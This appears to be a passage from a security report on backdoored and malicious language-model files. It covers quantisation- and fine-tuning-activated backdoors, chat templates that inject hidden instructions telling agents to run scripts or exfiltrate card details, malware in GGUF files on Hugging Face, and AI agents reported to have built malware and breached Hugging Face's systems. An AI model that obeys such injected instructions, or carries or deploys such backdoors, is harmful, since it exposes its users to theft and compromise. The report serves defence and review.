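| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answers naming McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% |

In full precision, the attacked models in the code rows wrote safer code than the originals, so a team choosing a model by its security score would have preferred them. The tests covered only the kinds of flaw that the attack targeted, so the low scores after quantisation don't measure the overall security of the models' code.

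*Mind the Gap* also tested four small models trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacked versions complied with 0–15% of such requests in full precision and 75–94% in a 4-bit GGUF format.

None of these backdoors needed a trigger in the prompt. Anyone who asked the quantised Gemma a few dozen ordinary questions would have noticed the advertising. These attacks rely on reviewers testing only the full-precision model.

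### Harder cases from 2026

In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) combined quantisation with an ordinary trigger to attack six models built to work as agents. In full precision, the models never misbehaved on the triggered test prompts. After quantisation, the attack succeeded 76–100% of the time in the most vulnerable format for each model and task. Without the trigger, the quantised models never called the attacker's tool, so testing them on ordinary prompts would have missed that backdoor too.

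In one demonstration, Liu and Yan ran two servers from byte-identical weights. The only difference was a setting that made one server quantise the model while loading it, and only that server misbehaved. A hash of the weights file would have matched on both. Statistics computed from the weights were also almost the same as those of a clean model.

The attacker may not need to supply the base model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) left the base model untouched and published only an adapter, which responds to the small changes that quantisation makes in the base. One of their adapters turns Llama 3.1 8B into a content filter. With the base in full precision, it wrongly passed 7.3% of requests on a banned topic, the same share as a clean adapter. With the base quantised in five different ways, it passed 48–94%. The clean adapter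 passed 7.7% under NF4, one of those five methods. Similar attacks using adapters for labelling financial news and choosing software tools succeeded 88–100% of the time.

### Why testing one format doesn't clear another

Dardini and colleagues built translation models that swapped "friendly" and "hostile" when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. They designed the attack for an 8-bit format, then tested it in others. One model swapped 84% of the terms in the 8-bit format, 46% in NF4 and 5% in FP4, although NF4 and FP4 both use 4 bits. Another model swapped 86% in the 8-bit format and about 5% in NF4. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn, but the comparison between formats doesn't depend on that.

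A reviewer also can't pick one format as the worst case and test only that. In Liu and Yan's 18 combinations of model and task, the most vulnerable format was sometimes NF4, sometimes FP4 and sometimes 8-bit.

Quantisation also does not reliably remove an ordinary backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports that backdoors in several image-reading models either survived quantisation or disappeared only because the model stopped working properly.

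### Repairing a quantised model

The simplest defence adds small random changes to the weights before quantisation, so that they no longer round as the attacker planned. For Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code in the 8-bit version from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss of programming ability. A tenth of that noise raised it only to 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model. The right amount varies by model. On Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 did noticeable damage.

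*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares noise with several newer defences. The next table shows its results for one attack that makes quantised models answer harmful requests, taken from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026). The last column shows the change in a general knowledge score, averaged over several attacks.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen2.5 3B | Attack success, Gemma 2 2B | Knowledge score, Gemma (points) |
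|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 91.7% | – |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 33.1% | 43.3% | +1.7 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0.2% | 0% | −2.7 |
| FlipGuard | 22.7% | 0% | −2.7 |
| QVec | 0% | 0% | −11.4 |
| QuantGuard | 0.2% | 63.0% | −0.3 |
| ReQOR | 0% | 0% | +0.9 |

Defenders who use added noise, FlipGuard or QVec (from *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, 2026) choose the settings by measuring how well the attack still works, so they need to know the attack. QuantGuard and ReQOR don't require that knowledge.

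ReQOR compares the full-precision and quantised versions of a model on harmless text and adds a correction where they differ most. It therefore can't repair a GGUF file whose full-precision original is missing. Because it uses the original as its trusted reference, it would probably also preserve any ordinary backdoor already in the original.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Fine-tuning can activate a hidden behaviour too. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) prepared models that behaved normally until a user trained them on harmless data. The attacker did not need access to that data. The backdoors in the previous section, by contrast, work from the start and survive the user's training.

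Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned each model separately on datasets of general instructions, programming, maths and medical questions. They did not use the medical dataset in the refusal tests. The table gives the range of results across the datasets.

| Model | Behaviour | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Clean model after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Names McDonald's | 0.3% | 0.1–48.3% | 0–0.1% |
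| Phi-2 | Names McDonald's | 0.3% | 0.6–65.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Answers harmful requests | 14.2% | 51.5–93.0% | 8.8–32.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Answers harmful requests | 3.1% | 55.5–94.7% | 11.0–42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Refuses ordinary requests | 1.8% | 0.7–25.2% | 0.4–4.0% |
| Phi-2 | Refuses ordinary requests | 4.6% | 6.0–21.7% | 0.5–6.3% |

The advertising did not appear after training on general instructions, probably because those examples trained the model to answer without it. After training on maths, it appeared in up to 65% of answers to general questions. A user who then tested the model only on maths could easily have missed it.

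Tests by Gloaguen and colleagues only partly support their claim that the attack is robust to the user's training choices. On Llama 3.2 1B, full fine-tuning on medical questions produced advertising in 43.6% of answers, compared with 8.8% for LoRA. On programming, the figures were 12.7% and 0.2%. So LoRA, which tends to leave an ordinary backdoor intact, is less likely to activate this kind. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, kept advertising below 5% of answers on every dataset. The researchers argue that an attacker who publishes a popular model needs only some of its users to choose settings that activate the backdoor.

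The experiments used models of up to 3 billion parameters because the attack takes much more computing than ordinary fine-tuning. A defender can test for it with fairly little computing, since the behaviour appears within a few hundred training steps. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest quantising the model or adding noise as a quicker way to reveal the behaviour. The defender should compare the results with those of a trusted model after the same training, because fine-tuning weakens refusals in clean models as well.

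### Treating every converted form as a new artefact

A registry that approves a model and lets each team convert it has approved files that it has never seen. It should instead treat each quantised, merged or fine-tuned form as a new artefact, with its own tests and signature. The signed record should include:

- the hash of the source model and of any adapter;
- the converter, its version and all its settings, including any sample text it used to choose the rounding;
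- the hash of the converted file or, if the software quantises the model while loading it, the loading settings and software version;
- the tests that the organisation ran on this form, and their results.

Li, Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a compromised quantisation tool carries out the attack by controlling whether weights round up or down. An organisation can avoid that risk by converting models itself with a tool it trusts. But this doesn't make a malicious source model safe, because the other attacks in this section work with uncompromised tools. The source model should therefore come from a publisher the organisation trusts, even if it passes tests in full precision.

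In-house conversion also gives the reviewer both forms to compare. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose running the same labelled prompts through each and calculating, for every group c of prompts,

H(c) = (prompts right in full precision but wrong after quantisation) / (all prompts in group c)

The reviewer rejects the converted form if H exceeds a chosen limit in any group. Suppose a content filter's test set has 10,000 prompts, 200 of them about illegal drugs, and quantisation makes the filter wrongly pass 130 of those 200. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.3 points, which might look like normal rounding loss, but H for the drug prompts is 65%. The method works only if the prompts include the attacker's topic or trigger, so Liu and Yan recommend combining it with a search for triggers.

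### When one model has dozens of variants

*Mind the Gap* notes that third parties usually make the GGUF copies of a model, partly because the conversion takes more computing. Egashira and colleagues counted more than 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face. If five people each upload nine formats of one model, a reviewer has 45 files to test, and running 5,000 prompts on each would produce 225,000 answers to check. An organisation can cut this to 10,000 answers by approving two formats, making both itself and blocking the rest.

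A public hub can't limit its users in this way, but it could test quantised behaviour, as Egashira and colleagues urged in 2024. A short screening test would be feasible. Given 100 ordinary prompts, the quantised Llama in the first results table would refuse at least 20 on average, compared with one or two in full precision. Screening 70,000 models this way would take seven million answers. The test would catch frequent advertising or refusals, but not a backdoor that needs a trigger as well as quantisation. Detecting insecure code would need separate prompts.

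For third-party copies, a hub could also repeat the conversion from the stated source with the same tool and settings, then compare the result with the uploaded file. If the tool always produces the same output, a match confirms where the weights came from, but not that they are safe. The check should cover the whole file, because a GGUF file can also contain a chat template, which an uploader can change without altering any weights.

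## Malicious model files on Hugging Face in November 2026

In late November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün found attackers using the chat templates of GGUF files, and unused space at the end of those files, to target people who run models on their own computers. Neither attack relied on a backdoor in the weights. Malspark, a security project, published the findings on 27 November as *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026).

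### What the scan found

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, totalling 2.56 petabytes of weights. Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) explains that one person could cover this much because the scanner fetched only the beginning and end of each GGUF file and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running any of them. Düzgün then removed security tests and research samples by hand, which left five malicious models from two accounts.

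| Account | Downloads of each model by 27 November | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 1,488 and 458 | A Windows program hidden in the model file, and a template that gets the user to start it |
| timdedid | 271, 136 and 75 | A template that tells AI agents to download and run a script |

The downloads total 2,428. Düzgün calls them victims in the title but notes in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Loading one of these files did no harm on its own, because a person or an agent still had to run a command. Düzgün concludes that the number of affected users is at most the number of downloads, but this may not hold, since one download can supply a whole company. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

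Reports disagree about whether the models were still online, mainly because they describe different days. Düzgün found all five available on 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them for breaching its content policy. The download count had risen from 1,502 on the day of the scan to 2,807 by then, so the 2,428 in Faisal's headline is too low as a total "before takedown".

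Disabling the repositories didn't remove every copy. On 29 November, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid models still available in the public library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The file's hash matched the malicious one, and the page showed 173 downloads. Anyone who had downloaded a model from either site still had it.

### The two hiding places

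A chat template prepares the text that the model reads, so it can add a system message. This is an instruction that normally comes from the developer, and models are trained to treat it as authoritative. The chat window doesn't show the added message. Programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system, but these attackers didn't need to escape from it because they only wanted to change what the model read.

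The other hiding place comes from the layout of a GGUF file. The file starts with a header and metadata, including the template. A table then lists the model's tensors (blocks of numbers such as weight matrices), and the tensors themselves follow. If tensor i starts oᵢ bytes into the data section and takes up sᵢ bytes, the model ends at

end = (start of the data section) + (largest value of oᵢ + sᵢ)

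Programs that run the model read only the parts listed in the table, so they ignore anything after this point and give no warning. Mir2k put an 11.47-megabyte Windows program there. It would add only about 0.2% to a five-gigabyte model, too little to notice from the file size. But a reviewer who calculates where the model should end will find the extra bytes, even if the attacker compressed or disguised them.

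The safetensors loader does this calculation itself and rejects a file if the tensors listed in the header don't exactly fill the rest of the file, so nobody can append a program to it. However, a repository with safetensors weights keeps its chat template in a separate file, usually `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. The loader doesn't check that file, and a harmful template works just as well there as inside a GGUF file.

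Düzgün also released a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes and can rebuild a clean GGUF file with the same weights. In the lab, Düzgün also hid data in other parts of the format, so a GGUF file that ends in the right place can still contain hidden data.

### A template that changed after upload

Mir2k uploaded both models with normal templates and replaced the templates days later. The dates below come from Faisal and from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

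| Date | Event | What a download that day contained |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November | Mir2k creates 14 repositories and uploads one model | Hidden program, normal template |
| 24 November | Mir2k uploads the other model | Hidden program, normal template |
| 26 November | Mir2k replaces both templates twice, about nine hours apart | Hidden program, harmful template after the change |
| 27 November | Düzgün publishes the findings | Hidden program, harmful template |
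| 28 November | Faisal reports that Hugging Face has disabled the models | Nothing |

The new template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency.

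Mir2k's models didn't contain a backdoor in this report's sense, because the template needed no trigger. A reviewer who asked a single question on 27 November would have seen the strange command, but on 24 November would have seen normal answers and a normal template, and could easily have approved the model.

If the organisation's servers fetched the newest version each time, they would have picked up the harmful template two days later without another review. Servers that kept using the approved file would have avoided the template. They would still have stored the hidden program, but nothing would have started it. A GGUF template is part of the model file, so changing it changes the file's hash, and a server that accepted only the approved hash would have rejected the new version.

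An organisation can also supply its own reviewed template, which llama.cpp and Ollama use instead of the one in the file. This would have disabled the templates from both accounts, but the program at the end of Mir2k's files would have remained.

Mir2k's other 12 repositories were empty and were named after models that people expected soon, such as `Qwen4-27B`. Local Model Watch notes that Mir2k may have planned to fill them when the real models came out and many people would be searching for those names.

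### A template aimed at coding agents

The timdedid account published three identical copies of a small Qwen model and promoted them to people who work in security. The models' template added a fake system instruction only when the user's latest message contained the words "What is". The instruction was for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it out of sight.

Mir2k needed a person to run a command, while timdedid targeted software that could run one without asking. KIberblick points out that timdedid's attack works only if the model obeys the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

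This template does meet the definition of a backdoor, but its trigger is far more common than Lelle's citation of an internet standard. If 5% of a reviewer's questions contained "What is", a test of 100 questions would have a more than 99% chance of including that phrase. The reviewer might still miss the problem if they tested the model in an ordinary chat window, where it has no tools to misuse. Finding it reliably would require testing the model as an agent, in an isolated environment that records every command it tries to run.

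### How well template backdoors work

Pillar Security, a security company, had described hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, later measured how well they work. Write T(m) for the text that the original template produces from a conversation m, and I for the attacker's instruction. The backdoored template produces

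T′(m) = I followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), if it does not

Without the trigger, the modified template gives the model exactly the same text as the original. A validation test that never includes the trigger therefore can't distinguish the two templates, however large the test is. The weights are also unchanged, so a scan of them would correctly find nothing wrong.

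Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with up to 72 billion parameters. One template contained instructions to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions, and others contained instructions to include the attacker's web address. They also tested three of the models as agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel.

| What they measured | Backdoor inactive | Backdoor active |
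|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Answers with the web address in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with the address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Attacker's task completed, Mistral 8B agent | At most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| Attacker's task completed, GPT-OSS 20B agent | At most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| Attacker's task completed, Qwen3 8B agent | At most 0.8% | 19.2% |

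The models behind these averages differed widely. With the backdoor active, Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2% of the factual questions correctly, while Qwen3 4B answered 67.6% correctly. Accuracy fell further in the larger Llama models than in the smaller ones. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, but acknowledge that they haven't shown this to be the cause. In most of its failures, the Qwen3 agent either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, so its lower figure doesn't mean it recognised the attack.

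They repeated the tests on four inference engines, the programs that load and run models: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average, as expected if every engine runs the same template. They tried only three of the 18 models on all four engines.

Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because they look for malicious instructions in emails, web pages and other material that reaches the model later. On another set of agent tasks, one defence reduced the attack's success rate on Mistral from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

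In a more realistic demonstration, Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a made-up payment card. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three trials that stopped before the checkout.

A template is much easier to inspect than weights. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing it with the version the model's developer published. Their own backdoors would appear in that comparison as fewer than ten added lines. They doubt that this would work across a whole hub, because many people change templates for good reasons. In an internal registry with a few dozen models, someone could read every difference.

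A hub might be able to read every template too, since most are copies. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes per template, reviewers could read all the distinct ones in about 520 hours. After that, they would need to read only new ones.

### Malware that runs when a model loads

Other attackers run code from the model's repository and don't need the model to answer anything. Some models require their own Python code, and a repository's `config.json` can name the files to run. Hugging Face's software is supposed to run them only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk across model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face.

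The security company JFrog reported a case on 24 November, three days before the Malspark findings. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a program for stealing passwords and access keys, disguised as a version of Llama 3.2. The program ran if a user loaded the model with custom code enabled. The attacker also put the program in two pickle files and tried to use the chat template to escape the template engine. Current versions of PyTorch block the pickles by default, and Hugging Face's transformers library blocks that kind of template.

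JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and sent the agent's keys to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. Five hours later, the same account published another model with no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no stolen data from real victims.

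The `trust_remote_code` setting itself has also had flaws. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators. In each case, the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could get code past the check. One flaw let a publisher change the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps.

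Another variant skipped the check when the library loaded a model from a local copy. This matters for internal registries because they usually distribute local copies. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 on 1 May. Zafran Security, which published the research in July, also reported a similar flaw in transformers, and Hugging Face has acknowledged it.

An organisation can reduce these risks by keeping its libraries up to date, leaving custom code disabled, and loading new models on a machine that holds no passwords or keys. These measures would not have stopped Mir2k's template, which needs no custom code.

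### What the hub's scanners look for

Hugging Face runs several checks on uploaded files, and each looks for a particular kind of problem.

| Check | What it looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus scan | Known malware | New or disguised programs, and files of 2 GB or more |
| Pickle scan | Suspicious functions that a pickle calls on | Harmful code in other kinds of file |
| Scanners from the companies Protect AI and JFrog | Unsafe model formats and harmful code | Ordinary template logic that adds instructions |

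KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's documentation gives a 2 GB limit for antivirus scans. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion parameters, which take up more than 2 GB even at two bits per weight, so the scan would normally have skipped it. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

Scanners can also miss the kind of malware they are designed to find. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a model uploaded in March 2026 that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The harmful code was in plain text, but every scanner on the hub missed it because none could read the type of archive that contained it. Hugging Face removed the model after receiving a report.

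Template backdoors are harder for these scanners to detect because they contain no malware. Fogel and colleagues uploaded a backdoored Phi-4 model to Hugging Face, and it passed every scan. They had warned the company about such templates in June 2025, but Hugging Face decided the templates weren't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, a program for running local models, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

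These checks don't test for backdoors in the weights either. Lelle's poisoned adapters contain no malware, so Düzgün's scan would pass them, as would even a perfect malware scanner.

### How rare are malicious models?

Düzgün found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, so someone who picked a repository at random would have about a one in 45,000 chance of getting one of them.

The risk is higher for people looking for "uncensored" models, which someone has modified to remove refusals. All five malicious models carried labels of this kind. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the hub held more than 6,500 such models in July. Five out of 6,500 is one in 1,300, so the label alone is little evidence that a model is malicious. But the original developer rarely publishes an uncensored version, so users have to trust whoever modified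 it.

Attackers also use the hub in simpler ways. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, pages for hosting small applications, that advertised fake video game cheats. That is about 700 times the number of malicious models in the Malspark scan.

The scan's count is probably a minimum for the attacks it looked for, because it covered public repositories online on one day and couldn't include the 13 that Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. Fogel and colleagues also warn that an attacker who expects a template scanner can write a template it won't recognise.

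The scan provides no estimate of how many repositories have backdoors in their weights. If one repository in 100,000 had such a backdoor, the hub would have held about 33 such repositories on 26 November, and Düzgün would still have reported the same five models.

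## Model names, pinned versions and internal registries

Most software fetches a model from Hugging Face by a name such as `Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct`. The part before the slash is the account that published the model, and the rest is the model's own name. Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* (September 2025) that the same name can later lead to a stranger's files.

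### Names that change hands

When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name again. If they upload a model under the old model's name, every program that still requests that model will receive their files. Until someone does this, those programs get an error, which may prompt their owners to investigate.

Users get less warning if the organisation transferred its models to another account before deleting the old one, for example after a takeover. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working. If a stranger then registers the old account's name, the redirect stops and programs receive the stranger's model without interruption.

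Saraf and Balassiano looked for reusable names on several platforms that offer models from Hugging Face. On two platforms, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing a program that gave them remote access.

| Where they looked | What they found | Response described in their report |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Vertex AI | They deployed their replacement model and got into the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud | Since their February 2025 report, Google scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment |
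| Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry | They deployed a replacement and gained the permissions of the server running it | They informed Microsoft, but describe no change |
| Kaggle, Google's data science site | Several listed models had reusable names | None described |
| Open-source projects | Thousands of code repositories referred to reusable names | None described |

Google's daily scan might miss an abandoned name if someone registers it before the next scan, because the model may no longer look abandoned. Saraf and Balassiano also told Hugging Face about the risk, but wrote that it still existed when they published.

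Adapters are exposed too, because their configuration files identify the base model by name. Anyone who takes over that name can replace the base model without changing the adapter.

### Counterfeit models

Attackers can also publish under a new name that looks right. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, published by an account called Open-OSS. The copy had almost the same model card as the original, but it came with a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. By 7 May it was among the hub's top trending repositories and had more than 200,000 downloads, so its popularity was no evidence that it was genuine.

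In October, the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If a user allowed custom code, a hidden program started before the model loaded and used the server to mine cryptocurrency. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

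The most popular counterfeit had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though it contained no model. The number of infected servers is unknown and may be far smaller than the download count. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

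Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. By 31 October, when Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular counterfeit, but a copy from another account was still available.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Users of a hub are also at risk if someone breaks into the hub itself. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish. Fortune (2026) dates the intrusion to 9–13 July and reports that OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were involved.

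The agents used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software and run code on one of its machines. They then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers). They accessed some internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

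Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or Spaces. It was more definite about its own software, saying it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that the intruders may still have had the access to publish an unauthorised package, even though none was found.

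The incident shows why a hash from the hub isn't enough to verify a model file. Someone who could change the hub's storage and database could replace both the file and the hash displayed beside it, and a user who checked one against the other would find that they matched.

A registry that had recorded the hash before the intrusion would detect the change. It could also download its approved models again after such an incident and compare them with its records. But its records can't help with a model it first downloaded while the intruders had access. For that, it would need an earlier copy from someone else or a signature from the developer, which the next section explains.

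### Controls for an internal registry

An organisation can protect itself against many of these problems by restricting its servers to models from an internal registry. The registry needs several controls because each one stops a different kind of failure.

The registry keeps a list of **verified publishers**, accounts that it has confirmed through the developers' own websites. The list would have excluded both counterfeits, whatever their download counts. It doesn't stop a stranger from taking over a listed name, and many useful adapters come from individuals whom nobody can verify this way.

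A registry pins a model by requesting one exact commit instead of the newest version. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so someone who takes over the model's name can't put different files under the old identifier, and the request fails. A branch or version tag doesn't give the same protection because the publisher can move it to another commit. The adapter and its base model each need a pin, and the registry should check the hashes of the downloaded files in case the hub returns the wrong ones.

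Pinning keeps an approved model exactly as it was, including anything harmful in it. It would have kept out Mir2k's later template, but not the program Düzgün found, which was already in the file. A pinned copy of one of Lelle's poisoned adapters would deliver the same backdoor to every server.

With an **internal mirror**, an organisation's servers load models from its own copy and never contact the hub. Renamed accounts, deleted repositories and outages at the hub can't affect them. But the mirror needs protection, because an attacker who can change its files can reach every server that uses it. According to Fortune, an internal cache of software packages was vulnerable in the July incident.

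A quarantine keeps new files where ordinary users and servers can't load them until the checks are complete. The waiting period also gives other people time to find problems. Hugging Face disabled Mir2k's models within six days of the first upload, so a seven-day wait would have been long enough. It might not have been long enough for the fake Qwen2 models, because that campaign began in September. A backdoor in the weights can go unnoticed for much longer.

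**No remote code.** The registry rejects models that need their own Python files, and its servers keep `trust_remote_code` switched off. This would have stopped the fake Qwen2 models. However, Pluto Security found a flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library that let a model run code even with the setting off. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), the attacker only had to edit the model's configuration file. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in March, three months before Pluto Security disclosed it, so organisations that updated promptly were already protected. A registry can also reject configuration settings it doesn't recognise.

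**No account should be able to both upload and approve models.** Otherwise, someone who steals one password can put a malicious model into production. This also applies to automated systems. For example, the program that downloads models should be able to place files in quarantine but not release them.

**Deployment only of approved hashes.** This stops an engineer from copying an unreviewed adapter straight to a server, and it catches changes made after approval. Since many files affect behaviour, the registry can combine their names and hashes, in alphabetical order, into one identifier:

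release ID = SHA-256(name₁, hash₁, name₂, hash₂, …, nameₙ, hashₙ)

Changing, adding or removing any file changes the ID. A server calculates the ID before loading the model and stops if the ID isn't on the approved list. The files should include the loading settings, because those settings alone caused the difference between Liu and Yan's two servers.

### Red Hat's version

Red Hat described one implementation in September 2026, using the email-sending adapter from the section on updates. It focuses on a vLLM option that lets anyone with access to the server load an adapter while the server is running. The option is off by default and carries a warning in vLLM's code that it is only for local development. If an organisation leaves it on, an attacker can load a backdoored adapter, use it and remove it, leaving almost no trace.

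Red Hat recommends that servers load only approved adapters, at startup, from a private registry that identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash. One of its products can block a server from starting with the risky option switched on, and another applies the same rule to all of an organisation's clusters. A third includes a model registry that tracks approved versions, though Red Hat still labelled this a technology preview.

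Red Hat sells these products. It actually ran the attack, but it presents the defences mainly as sample configurations. In one sample, a comment describes the adapter as pinned by its hash, but the line only gives a folder named after a version. Someone could replace the file in that folder, so another part of the system would have to check the hash.

These measures stop people from loading unapproved adapters, but the server would still have loaded the backdoored adapter if a reviewer had approved it. Red Hat's sample network rule wouldn't have stopped the theft either, because it limits who can send requests to the model, and the data left through the assistant's email tool. Allowing that tool to send email only to company addresses would have blocked the transfer, whatever the weights contained.

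### Admitting an adapter

Suppose the hospital from the first section wants to use an adapter that summarises medical notes. Its registry could handle the request like this.

| Day | What happens | What the registry records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A developer requests the adapter, and the registry downloads one exact commit into quarantine | The source account, the commit, the hash of every file and the developer's name |
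| 1 | Software checks the file formats, scans for malware and confirms that the adapter contains no custom code | The results and the version of each tool |
| 2–6 | Reviewers test the adapter on the hospital's approved base model, with ordinary notes and a range of added phrases | The prompts, answers and settings |
| 7 | A reviewer who didn't request the adapter approves it | The release ID, the exact base model and the permitted use |
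| 20 | Engineers merge the adapter, quantise the result and test both new files | A new entry for each file, with its parents |
| 150 | An outside researcher publishes a trigger that makes the adapter leave drug allergies out of its summaries | The recall, the reason and every affected file |

The approval covers one base model, at one precision, because the tests say little about how the adapter behaves on any other.

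The approval also covers only one use, summarising notes without access to email or other tools. If another team wants the same adapter for an assistant that can send messages, that team needs a new approval. The files haven't changed, but a hidden behaviour could now do more damage, and the reviewers never tested the adapter with an email tool.

The hospital followed its procedure correctly but still approved a backdoor, because none of its test prompts contained the trigger. The records make the recall much faster.

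### Finding every descendant

On day 150, the hospital withdraws its approval of the adapter's release ID, which prevents servers from loading it again. Servers already running keep the model in memory, so the hospital has to stop those separately. It also searches its logs for the trigger to find summaries that may omit an allergy. It keeps one locked copy of the adapter for testing.

Next it looks for files made from the adapter. Suppose the registry contains these entries.

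| File | Made from |
|---|---|
| Merge 1 | Base model and the recalled adapter |
| Merge 2 | Base model, the recalled adapter and a vocabulary adapter |
| Small 1 | Merge 1, quantised to 4 bits |
| Small 2 | Merge 2, quantised to 4 bits |
| Small 3 | Merge 2, quantised to 8 bits |
| Clinic model | Merge 1, fine-tuned on clinic letters |

The search starts with S₀, a set containing only the recalled adapter, and repeats one step:

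Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ together with every file that has a parent in Sₙ

The first step finds the two merges, and the second finds the other four files. A third finds nothing new, so the search stops. The hospital blocks all six files at once, then tests each with the trigger to see which still carry the backdoor. The vocabulary adapter stays in use because it wasn't made from the recalled adapter.

One incomplete entry can hide several files. If the engineers had forgotten to list the recalled adapter as a parent of Merge 2, the search would have missed that merge and both of its quantised copies. Searching for the adapter's hash wouldn't have found them either.

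The weights may still reveal the connection. If W is a matrix in the base model, W′ is the same matrix in a suspect model and BA is the adapter's update, the hospital can calculate the cosine similarity

s = ⟨W′ − W, BA⟩ / (‖W′ − W‖ ‖BA‖)

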